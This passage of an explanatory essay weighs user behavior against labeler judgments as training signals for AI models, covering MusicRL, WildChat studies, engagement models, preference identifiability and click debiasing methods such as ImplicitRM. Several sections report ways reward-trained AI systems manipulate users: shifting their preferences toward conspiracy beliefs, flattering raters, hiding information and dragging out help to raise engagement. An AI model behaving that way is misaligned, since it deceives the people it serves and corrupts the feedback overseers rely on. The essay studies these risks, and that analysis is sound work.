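| Prompt match and sound quality vs. original MusicLM | 83% |
| All three rewards vs. original MusicLM | 87% |
| All three rewards vs. prompt match and sound quality | 66% |
| All three rewards vs. user preferences | 62% |

On a five-point scale, the original model averaged 3.07, the two middle versions 3.54 each, and the combined version 3.82. So users' choices added something the other two rewards had missed. But this doesn't show that users are a better source than labelers, because nobody trained a version on labelers' overall preferences. Selected listeners also did the final judging, and if their tastes differ from users', the 74% may understate how much users would have liked the model trained on their choices.

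MusicRL also complicates the argument from intent. Users gave the trophy to the clip that matched the prompt better, according to the automatic measure, only 51.6% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices about as well without the prompt. Users seem to have picked the music they liked more, whatever they had asked for. But the two clips may often have matched the prompt equally well, or the automatic measure may have missed what users cared about. Taste was also hard to predict. The reward model predicted 60% of choices correctly, and the researchers agreed with users on 60% of a sample of 156 choices.

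Users don't share a single taste that a developer can train on, either. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints, it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. The complaint is good evidence of what that user wanted, but it doesn't justify making every pasta recipe vegan.

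### Real users are hard to simulate

Developers often train coding models in simulated environments, where the model works on copied files and runs real commands. In Cursor's post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write, "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." A programmer directs the work, changes their mind and loses patience. Developers can have another model play the programmer, but that model's mistakes then become part of the training. To avoid this problem, Cursor trains Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, on real sessions, and reports improvements.

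*UserRL* (2025), however, offers some evidence that simulated users are good enough for some purposes. Models trained in its eight environments, where language models played the users, also did well with different simulated users and, in certain evaluations, with real people. A simulated programmer can report that a test failed, for example, but is probably less reliable at predicting how much untidy code a real programmer will tolerate.

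### Training on real conversations

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, describes an attempt to train models on ordinary conversations. The researchers object that labelers judge isolated prompts in unnatural settings, and that the amount of labeled data depends on the budget instead of on how much people use the product. They used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of the user messages, people tried their request again and included some feedback on the previous answer, while only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction.

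Their first method, user-guided rewrites, starts from a message such as "Could you provide more details?" The model rewrites its previous answer to address the message, and the rewrite and the original become a preference pair for DPO. The second method, user-based rewards, covers requests that got no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a pair. Both methods also use a persona, a summary of the user's preferences drawn from their past conversations. Personas matter because users want different things. In a sample of 5,000, about 50% preferred expansive answers and 36% preferred concise ones.

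Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and compared it with versions that lacked the information about users. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model estimated whether a user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original. The other test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions that also uses a language model as the judge.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length |
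|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Rewards without personas | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| User-based rewards | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the large gains over the starting model also appear without the users' feedback or personas. On the first test, user-guided rewrites gained 19.5 points, compared with 13.8 for rewrites without feedback. On AlpacaEval, the information about users added less than a point with either method. It helped most on test questions about a particular user, as we would expect.

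Ten people also compared answers, and they preferred the two trained models to the starting model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. But they were judging on behalf of the original users, which is the kind of third-party judgment that learning from users is meant to replace. The conversations were also partly artificial, because Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. The users' complaints were therefore about the answers that had been removed.

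A separate experiment with simulated users raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users pointed out mistakes in math solutions using a dataset in which people had already marked the wrong steps. The result therefore shows the value of careful checking but gives little support to learning from ordinary users.

Other work on conversations points to modest benefits. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models without using a reward model. They showed the model the user's next message, measured how this changed the probability of each piece of its earlier answer, and trained it toward the changed probabilities. After training on 14,000 conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points there but lost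 1.2 points on a test of math and coding. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found gains on one benchmark but none on a harder one.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think such tests understate the value of feedback because language models judge it poorly. For planted errors that the larger model fixed only when given feedback, a strong judge preferred the corrected answer in just 54.6% of cases. This could explain part of the small difference on AlpacaEval, but testing that would require repeating the comparison with the original users.

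### What a judgment costs

Published prices for labeling vary a lot. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the price of human labeling from Google Cloud's rates, *HRLAIF* (2024) reported the cost of using three labelers per pair, and *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) used paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a rough figure for 2026.

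| Source | Human judgment | AI judgment |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 per comparison | $0.06 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 per pair, or roughly $0.90 | ¥0.32 for a prompt with nine answers |
| *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* | $0.36 per comparison | $0.002 |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt | Under $0.01 |

At these prices, the 300,000 pairs in MusicRL would have cost from about $108,000 to $300,000 or more. Fan was right about the marginal cost of user data, since recording one more click on a running product costs almost nothing. But AI judgments are also cheap, at less than $3,000 for the same number of pairs at the textbook's price. A company that only wants to save money can replace its labelers with a model without using its users' data. Thomas and colleagues propose using a small set of careful judgments from real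 searchers to choose a model and prompt, then having the model label the rest. In their tests at Bing, this matched searchers' preferences better than any group of human labelers they studied.

User feedback also needs processing before it can be used for training. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) built a reward model from WildChat that performed about as well as conventional ones, but the team first had to find the useful messages, because about 82% of follow-ups expressed no clear judgment of the previous answer. Some users also complained when the model had correctly refused a request. The team corrected 572 such labels in a dataset of about 186,000. Without that correction, their smaller reward model's accuracy at recognizing correct refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. In Jin and colleagues' work, user-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based tests with quality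 filtering and only 2.5 without it. The filter relied on an existing reward model, so the user data wasn't enough on its own.

Chouldechova and Mease could ask their labelers to leave out highly personal queries, but people who use a chatbot for their own purposes aren't thinking about what to leave out. Their conversations can contain medical details or a colleague's name, which the company has to remove or protect before training.

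Live training can also produce a worse product. For this reason, Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release. Its engineers had to change the reward when the model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Much of the spending on data pipelines, tests and monitoring is fixed, so it matters less to a company with millions of users. A small company that needs 10,000 comparisons may do better to buy them at $1 each.

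## The case against treating choices as what users want

Users may know what they want better than any labeler does and still not choose it. People finish a bag of chips they meant to save, and they click on headlines they expect to disappoint them. If a developer rewards a model for choices like these, more data and better training will make the model better at producing things that people choose but don't want. Economists were debating this gap between choosing and wanting long before developers trained models on clicks.

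### Revealed preference and its critics

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers without relying on utility, which economists used to explain purchases but couldn't observe. He started from the purchases themselves and assumed that consumers are consistent: if someone buys bundle A when they could have afforded bundle B, they won't buy B on another occasion when they could afford A. From this he derived most of what economists believed about how demand responds to prices. He later called the approach revealed preference.

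Samuelson's rule requires only that a buyer's choices be consistent. It doesn't assume that A makes the buyer happier than B, or that the buyer would stand by the purchase a week later. A gambler who bets every payday can satisfy the rule as well as a careful saver can. A developer who uses clicks as a reward makes the further assumption that the chosen option is better for the person.

Developers can rarely test whether a person's image picks are consistent. They would need to see that person choose between the same options at least twice, but an image generator makes new pictures for every request. A developer who trains on picks therefore has to assume consistency, while an economist with data on repeated purchases could check for it.

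Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected to the stronger reading in 1973 and 1977, arguing that choices also reflect habits, mistakes and what he called commitment. People act from commitment when they choose what they think is right even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Economists were using a single ranking to represent a person's interests, values and behavior, although these can differ. Sen later showed that choices also depend on which options are available. A polite guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the last one because taking it would be rude, even though the guest likes apples just as much in both cases.

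Commitment is probably the least troubling of these for training a model. A programmer who accepts a long-winded suggestion because the team's rules require it may dislike the style, but still wants code that follows the rules, and the tool should provide it. Habits and mistakes are more troubling because they can lead users to choose outputs that serve none of their purposes.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

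In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) analyze what happens when a platform learns from people who act on impulse. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of chips after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. They assume the platform's only goal is its users' happiness, so any harm comes from misreading behavior rather than greed.

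In the model, a user goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time. If an item appeals to the user's impulsive self, they go on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides. The reflective self also decides whether to open the platform at all, and it takes into account that the impulsive self may keep them there too long. Four numbers describe the situation:

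- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead during each item.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.

Engagement is the expected number of items the user goes through, and utility is the expected net value to the reflective self. A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one is worth v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as the items keep hooking them. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the two phases gives

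engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

A higher p therefore raises engagement and lowers utility. If utility would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, so that the user wants two items per visit on average:

| p | Unwanted items | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
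| 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.81 | None, because the user stays away | 0 | 0 |

If the platform runs A/B tests, which show different versions to randomly chosen users, and always keeps the version with higher engagement, it will move down the table. Engagement will rise steadily until users get nothing out of their visits, and a small step further will make them quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, engagement is always highest where the user's utility is zero.

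Content that hooks people is often more enjoyable as well. If v rises with p, for example as v = 3 + 2p, utility rises from 4 at p = 0 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5, where the user sees three items. Engagement is a good guide up to that point, but it keeps rising until p is about 0.88, where the user sees 9.5 items and utility has fallen to zero. The platform can't tell from visit length which side of the peak it is on.

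Engagement and utility can diverge even without impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it must either hook people more or hold their interest longer while giving them less per item. The second case fits a chat assistant that drags out its help. With p at 0 and W still at 1, one answer worth 6 that settles the matter gives an engagement of 1 and a utility of 5. If the assistant instead spreads its help over an average of four messages worth 2 each, engagement rises to 4 and utility falls to 4.

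The best reply to this objection is that its strength depends on what the product offers. In the same model, maximizing engagement harms users little if no content hooks people much and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.05, every item's average value is within 0.1 of 3, and people see two items at the best setting. The loss from maximizing engagement is then at most 0.56, compared with a utility of about 4.

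Experiments are needed to find out how much real use resembles the bad cases. Kleinberg and colleagues cite some in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and sometimes happier. Their conclusion also depends on treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Many people would agree with that, but someone who sees nothing wrong with an idle evening of videos could say the reflective self is just the more anxious of the two selves.

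### Why behavior can't settle the question

More data about behavior wouldn't show which of a person's conflicting choices reflect what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

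In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker and has a full house. She can call Bob's bet or fold, and she calls. She may want money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he has a better hand because he seems confident. Both explanations fit what she did, but they give her opposite goals.

The general result is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof is short, because one possible planner produces the observed behavior no matter what the person wants. Three readings in particular will fit anyone:

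- The person wants nothing in particular and simply acts this way.
- The person wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and always gets it wrong.

A developer who trusts every click adopts the second reading. The third is absurd, but behavior alone can't rule it out, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Choices alone therefore can't establish Jim Fan's claim that they are "exactly aligned" with what users want, however many users a product has.

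Scientists often break ties like this by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reading by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Once a program describes the behavior, each of the three readings takes only a little more code. Any sensible reading also has a mirror image, with both the wants and the planner reversed, that is about as simple. They also argue, as a conjecture, that a sensible reading is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

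Luce's formula for image picks has the same problem. The version given earlier assumes that people tend to choose what they like. We can make this assumption explicit by multiplying each utility by a number b that measures how reliably people choose the better option, so that an image's weight becomes exp(b · u). With b = −1, utilities of −2, −1, −1 and 0 give the same pick probabilities as the earlier lighthouses, which had utilities of 2, 1, 1 and 0 and b = 1. The developer assumes that b is positive, which rules out the reading that people tend to choose what they like less. That assumption is surely right, but it doesn't come from the log.

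Choices are hard to use as evidence of what users want when they have more than one plausible explanation. People who keep upscaling finely detailed pictures, for example, may love detail or may only be checking the picture. For most purposes, the possibility that users want the opposite of what they pick is not a concern.

People infer each other's wants all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what humans want and how they err. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient. Their theorem shows that a developer needs some assumption about error, but it doesn't show that the usual assumptions are bad.

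### Making the assumption explicit

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers the most useful reply. It proposes a single way to interpret many kinds of human behavior, from comparing two options to switching off a robot. The developer has to specify the options the person had, the result each option would lead to, and how reliably the person chooses better results. The developer then uses Luce's formula, replacing each option's utility with the reward of its result and using b to measure reliability.

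Writing down the user's options and their results prevents some mistakes. A user shown a grid of images can also leave without picking one, and a user who upscales an image to fix a hand is choosing the repaired picture, not the original. Jeon and colleagues note that people reward and punish a robot according to how it performed compared with what they expected, so a thumbs-down may mean that an answer was worse than the last one, even if it was fairly good.

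The developer can also give each signal its own b. If one image's utility is 1 higher than another's, people with b = 0.5 choose it 62% of the time and people with b = 2 choose it 88%. A developer might use the lower value for free picks and the higher one for upscales that use up GPU minutes. The same framework can combine several signals from one user, as long as their errors are independent.

The formula uses b to describe random errors, but impulses repeatedly push people in the same direction. Under this formula, every extra chip the guest eats is further evidence that they want chips. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated bad choices mislead methods that assume random error. Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

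So the theorem still applies to the reply, but the assumption is now explicit and other people can criticize it. A developer who trains directly on clicks makes the same kind of assumption without writing it down.

### When outputs change what people want

A product that people use every day can change what they want. A model rewarded for users' choices can therefore get more reward either by giving people what they want or by making them want what is easy to give.

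*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a man named Bob. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates them, so the first exposure earns a reward of −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns +100. The total is zero after two exposures and +100 after three, so any system that plans at least three steps ahead will get the most reward by converting him, although the original Bob would have objected.

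The reward in this example is accurate, since each exposure gets the score that Bob would give it at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward, and argue that feeds trained by reinforcement learning on clicks maximize something close to it.

They also prove a more general version for a person whose wants can change once and can't change back. Suppose the system can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it. If the system plans far enough ahead, every best strategy influences the person, meaning that the person's wants develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

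Planning over a shorter period helps, because some kinds of influence take many steps and others take time to produce a reward. But it doesn't remove the problem. Clickbait gets a click immediately and only later makes people lose trust in the recommendations, so a system that looks one step ahead will always choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

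A developer could instead train a reward model on people's current wants and keep it fixed. This creates a different risk, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected the data, the system will act to keep him that way. Retraining the reward model later may not help, because he may again say he wants the same things.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for a system whose users can change. Each goal either gives the system a reason to influence people in ways they may not want or is so cautious that the system often shouldn't act at all. One of the cautious goals lets the system act only if every possible version of the person would prefer that to its doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing. This would be a bad rule for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use in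 order to change. The same mathematics can describe a welcome or an unwelcome change, so developers still have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

The argument shows that there is an incentive to influence users, but a particular training run may never find a strategy that exploits it. The examples are also deliberately simple, and the researchers chose the rewards and changes in them. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait in feeds and sycophancy in chat models (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them) as documented behavior that fits the argument.

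### Labelers make choices too

A company can't avoid these problems just by hiring labelers. A labeler who marks one of two answers as better is also making a choice, and Jeon and colleagues treat this as the most obvious example of their framework. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it unchanged. A labeler who prefers the longer answer may value thoroughness or may be mistaking length for quality, and the label is the same in both cases.

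An answer can also influence the labelers who rate it, because they read it before judging it. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF can therefore teach a model to win over labelers by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

Still, labelers have some advantages over users. They don't get to keep the picture or watch the next video, so they have less reason to act on impulse, although they may want to finish the job quickly. A company can also give them test questions and measure how often they make mistakes. Choosing the right answers requires another normative assumption, but few people would dispute it for arithmetic or a broken line of code. And a labeler who compares isolated answers has much less time to be influenced by any one model than a person who talks to it every evening.

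The objection about impulse therefore applies more strongly to users' choices than to labelers' judgments. The identification problem affects both equally. Influence also affects both, but users are exposed to it for longer.

### Which objections survive for which products

A feed is the worst case, because users can stay on it without deciding to, and every extra minute can count as a reward. With an image generator, the user writes a prompt, has to choose a picture, and has a reason to stop once they have one they can use.

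Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to menus and find that having to choose interrupts the impulse to continue, but previews of the options can set off a new one. In the extended model, the user looks through the options in random order and immediately takes the first that appeals to the impulsive self. If each image has a 10% chance of doing so, a grid of four triggers an impulsive pick 34% of the time, rising to 76% if the chance is 30% per image. So even image picks could favor striking pictures over useful ones. The damage is limited, however, because all four images are attempts at the same request, and a user who regrets a pick can go back and take another.

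An image generator also has less opportunity to change its users. If the developer rewards each image only for whether the user picks it, training doesn't directly reward the generator for influencing later picks. Users' tastes could still drift slowly, even if no training run is set up to change them. People could get used to a service's usual style and pick it more often, and the developer could then train the next version on those picks.

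The table applies the arguments to some common signals. The ratings are judgments, and a product's design could change them.

| User's choice | Room for impulse | Room to change what the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the next video in a feed | Large, especially with autoplay | Large, through repeated exposure |
| Clicking a search result | Moderate, because a title can promise too much | Small for a single query |
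| Continuing a chat | Moderate, and the assistant can drag out its help | Large, because answers can change beliefs |
| Liking or copying a chat answer | Moderate | Large, because the answer can also persuade the user that it is good |
| Accepting a code suggestion | Moderate, because accepting is quicker than checking | Small for one suggestion, larger if it changes how someone programs |
| Picking an image | Moderate, but a bad pick costs little | Small, mostly through gradual changes in taste |
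| Paying for an upscale | Small | Small, for the same reason |

Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system could show people manipulative ads and then conclude from their purchases that they really like the products. Purchases can look especially deliberate because having to spend money filters out careless clicks, but it doesn't filter out choices that the system itself brought about.

The identification problem applies to every row of the table, but it matters less where the result can be checked in another way. If a programmer accepts a suggestion and the code fails its tests, the failure is good evidence that accepting it was a mistake, as long as everyone agrees that the code was supposed to pass. When a user copies a wrong answer about two medicines, no such test follows.

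## The case for correcting choices before training on them

Someone who asks a chat assistant when a museum opens may read the answer and close the tab. The log then shows an answer that nobody copied or liked, although the user got what they came for. This gap between approving of an output and acting on it differs from the gap between choosing and wanting, and it looks easier to correct. If an action is a biased measurement of approval, a developer who can estimate the bias can correct for it before training. Researchers have been doing this with search clicks for more than twenty years.

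### What search clicks reveal

A search engine can record each query, the links it showed and the links the user clicked. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims warned against taking a click as proof that a page is good. He cited data on three ranking methods that people had judged to differ substantially in quality. Over about 1,400 queries, the average position of the clicks was almost the same for all three, between 6.0 and 6.3. Users had apparently clicked the most promising links near the top, regardless of how good those links were.

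Joachims therefore treated clicks as comparisons. Suppose a user clicks links 1, 3 and 7. If they read from the top, they passed over link 2 before clicking link 3, so they probably preferred link 3. By the same reasoning, they preferred link 7 to links 2, 4, 5 and 6, which makes five preference pairs in all.

He tested this on a search engine that combined results from Google and four competitors. About 20 researchers and students at a German university used it for their ordinary searches, and he trained it on 260 of their queries. In a blind comparison after training, they clicked more of its links on 29 queries, more of Google's on 13, and equal numbers on the other 46. The group was small and had similar interests, which probably made its preferences easier to learn.

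The pairs depend on the assumption that people read results from top to bottom. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tested this in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005) by tracking students' eyes as they looked up answers on Google. The students mostly did read in that order. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and at the first 74% of the time. They looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more.

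Students might have clicked the first result because it was better, so the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and had judges rate the results separately. In 17 cases, the student clicked only one of the two and the judges rated the lower one better. Ten of those clicks went to the top result. The researchers call this trust bias, because people seem to rely on the search engine to put the best result first. Other students saw the whole page in reverse order and clicked results that the judges rated lower on average. A click therefore depends on a result's position and the results around it, as well as on its quality.

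Comparisons between a clicked link and the skipped links above it were more reliable. They agreed with the judges 81% of the time in the first round, while the judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the results made no significant difference. Comparing a clicked link with the unclicked one just below it gave 84% agreement, but this figure is misleading because Google's order was usually right. Someone who always clicked the first link without reading the results would have reached 62% agreement.

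### Weighting by inverse propensity

Comparing a clicked link with the skipped links above it can only produce preferences that contradict the ranking the user saw. A user who clicks only the top link produces no pairs. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel point out that a search engine trained on such pairs tends to reverse its own ranking unless the developer adds other constraints. Their alternative uses every click but gives more weight to clicks in places where users rarely look.

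The method depends on propensity, the probability that a user acts visibly on an output, whatever they think of it. On a search page, this depends mostly on whether the user looks that far down. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) defines it that way in comparing the correction of old logs with changing what users see. Suppose everyone looks at position 1 but only one user in ten looks at position 10. Of 1,000 users, 300 click the top result and 50 click the tenth. Dividing each count by its propensity gives 300 and 500, so the tenth result would probably have received more clicks if everyone had seen both.

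The proof is short. Let r be the probability that a user who sees a result finds it relevant, and let p be the propensity. In the simplest case, the user clicks with probability p · r. If each click counts as 1/p, the average count per user is p · r · (1/p) = r, and the position drops out. To train a new ranking, the developer minimizes

(1/N) · Σ rank(y) / p(y),

where the sum runs over all clicked results y in N searches. Here rank(y) is the position the new ranking would give the result, and p(y) is the propensity at the position where the user found it. Training moves clicked results toward the top, with the most weight on those that users had to scroll down to find. The developer doesn't have to decide whether users rejected the other results or never saw them.

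This works only if every relevant result has some chance of being seen and the propensities depend only on things the developer has recorded. The developer also has to know the propensities, which Joachims and his coauthors measured with a small experiment. For some searches, they moved the top result to a lower position and compared how often people clicked it in each place. If 40% of users click a result at the top and 10% click the same result at position 5, then position 5 gets about a quarter as much attention as the top.

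In simulations based on rated search results from Yahoo, a ranking trained on weighted clicks came close to one trained on all the manual ratings. A ranking trained on unweighted clicks barely improved as the data grew, and five times as many clicks made no difference. More users reduce random error but not a bias they all share. This matters for Jim Fan's claim about scale, because adding uncorrected choices can stop improving a model long before a company runs out of users.

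Joachims and colleagues also ran a live test on a search engine for scientific articles. After a week of swaps, they used three weeks of clicks to train one ranking with the weights and one without. The weighted ranking won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. The trial was small, but it shows that even a simple correction can help on real traffic.

### From search results to chat answers

The same arithmetic applies to a chat assistant that records when people copy an answer. Suppose the assistant gives factual answers to some prompts and conversational replies to others. People often copy facts into a document, but they rarely copy a conversational reply, even if they liked it.

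| | Factual answers | Conversational replies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that satisfy the user | 60% | 80% |
| Satisfied users who copy | 50% | 5% |
| Answers copied | 30% | 4% |
| Copied, divided by propensity | 60% | 80% |

The factual answers look more than seven times as good as the conversational replies when judged by raw copies, although users like the conversational replies more. A model trained on those copies could learn to answer "I've been feeling tired lately" with a list of facts. Dividing by the propensity ranks the conversational replies higher, in line with what users like.

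The correction also amplifies noise. In a sample of 1,000 conversational replies, we would expect 40 copies, give or take about 6. Each copy gets a weight of 20, so the corrected figure of 80% has a typical error of about 12 percentage points. For 1,000 factual answers, the error is about 3 points. Developers can limit the noise by setting a minimum propensity, which is called clipping, but this lets some of the bias back in.

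Wrong propensity estimates can also undo the correction. If the developer thinks 10% of satisfied users copy conversational replies, the corrected figure falls to 40%, and the factual answers wrongly come out ahead again. In simulations, Joachims and his coauthors found that overestimating small propensities was tolerable, but underestimating them could do harm.

A search engine can move a result without changing it, but a developer can't turn a factual answer into a conversational one and keep everything else the same. If the log records only that 4% of users copied, it could be that 80% of users were satisfied and 5% of those copied, or that 5% were satisfied and 80% of those copied.

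### ImplicitRM and its four groups

A recent method called ImplicitRM tries to estimate satisfaction and propensity together from the log. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, start from a simple equation:

observed action = preference × willingness to act.

Each term is 0 or 1. A copy appears in the log only if the user liked the answer and was willing to act on it. This gives four groups, three of which look the same to the developer:

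| Group | Liked the answer? | Willing to act? | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | A copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No copy |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No copy |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No copy |

A developer who counts every uncopied answer as disliked gets the third group wrong. To avoid this, ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model. For each prompt and answer, one network estimates the probability p that the user liked the answer, and the other estimates the probability t that the user was willing to act. If there was no copy, the probabilities of the three remaining groups are

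- (1 − p) · t / (1 − p · t) for negative and active
- p · (1 − t) / (1 − p · t) for positive and passive
- (1 − p) · (1 − t) / (1 − p · t) for negative and passive.

For an uncopied conversational reply, p is 0.8 and t is 0.05, so the chance that the user liked it is 0.76 / 0.96, or 79%. For an uncopied factual answer, the chance is 43%. During training, ImplicitRM calculates these probabilities from its current estimates and holds them fixed while it adjusts both networks, counting the uncopied conversational reply as 79% liked and 21% disliked. It then recalculates the probabilities from the new estimates and repeats the process.

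Wang and colleagues prove that if the group probabilities are right, the training loss is on average the same as if the developer knew every user's true preference. In the example, 4% of the conversational replies were copied and count fully as liked, which adds 4 points. The other 96% each count as 79% liked, which adds 76 points, so the total is 80%, the true rate.

But the theorem assumes that the group probabilities are right, and calculating them depends on the satisfaction rate, which is what the developer is trying to find. Suppose training starts from the opposite estimates, with 5% of users satisfied and 80% willing to act. An uncopied reply then has about a 1% chance of being liked. Adding the 4% of replies that were copied gives a satisfaction rate of 5% again, so the calculation returns the wrong estimate it started with. The same happens with any two estimates whose product is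 4%.

Patterns across many prompts can rule out some of these combinations. But if we swap the two estimates for every prompt, the predicted copy rates stay the same. The two networks have the same shape and take the same text as input, so the likelihood can't determine which one represents preference. This is a narrower version of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified for wants and biases.

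Estimating both the relevance of search results and the effect of their position from click logs alone can fail. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) describes an attempt to learn both from real search clicks, without moving any results. People look less at lower results, but the learned estimates of how likely people were to look at each position did not fall with rank. The researchers suspected that invalid clicks and other biases had interfered. They switched to fixed weights based on how many clicks each position received, rising from 1 at the top to 2.51 at position 10. Those weights were more stable, but lower results also get fewer clicks because they tend to be worse, so part of the correction removes a real difference in quality.

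### How well ImplicitRM worked

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets that contained ratings. They hid some of the positive labels to imitate users who like an answer without acting on it, then checked how well each method recovered the original labels. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
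|---|---|---|---|
| Counting no action as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Plain inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best competing method on that dataset | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM came first on this measure on all three datasets, though a competing method had a lower average absolute error on two of them. On HelpSteer, plain inverse propensity weighting did worse than no correction. This weighting still counted uncopied answers as disliked, so it addressed only part of the problem.

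Both parts of ImplicitRM improved its predictions. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell from 0.787 to 0.685 when the researchers stopped allowing for users who liked an answer without acting, and to 0.646 when they froze its estimate of users' willingness to act. The correction mattered most when actions were rare. On UltraFeedback, the lead over the uncorrected method was about 0.65 when 10% of liked answers had an action, and 0.10 when 90% did. This is encouraging because users of many real products probably copy answers only rarely.

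The researchers also used the reward models to train two language models to refuse harmful requests. Another language model judged the larger model's answers on HarmBench, a test with adversarial prompts. It rated 92.6% of them safe when training used ImplicitRM, compared with 83.8% for the uncorrected reward model and 90.6% for the best competing method.

However, all of the feedback was simulated. The UltraFeedback ratings came from GPT-4, and the PKU-SafeRLHF labels measured how harmful an answer was, which people's copying would reveal little about. The simulation made a user's chance of acting depend on whether the answer was good, not on the kind of prompt, so it left out the difference between factual and conversational prompts that Wang and colleagues use to motivate the method. They also assume that every copy means approval and leave accidental clicks to future work.

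The results show that ImplicitRM can recover hidden labels under the conditions its designers chose. A more convincing test would use a real product's log and a survey of a random sample of users, including those who copied nothing, on whether they liked the answer. Several of the researchers work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, so they may be able to run such a test.

### What users type next

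Complaints identify answers that users disliked, which copies don't. Search researchers noticed a similar signal early on, which is that people often reword a query when they don't find what they want. In *Query Chains*, Radlinski and Joachims used these sequences of searches to create new preference pairs. If someone searches twice and clicks a result only the second time, that result is probably better than the ones they passed over in the first search. Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) found that such comparisons were accurate across a chain of queries as well as within a single one.

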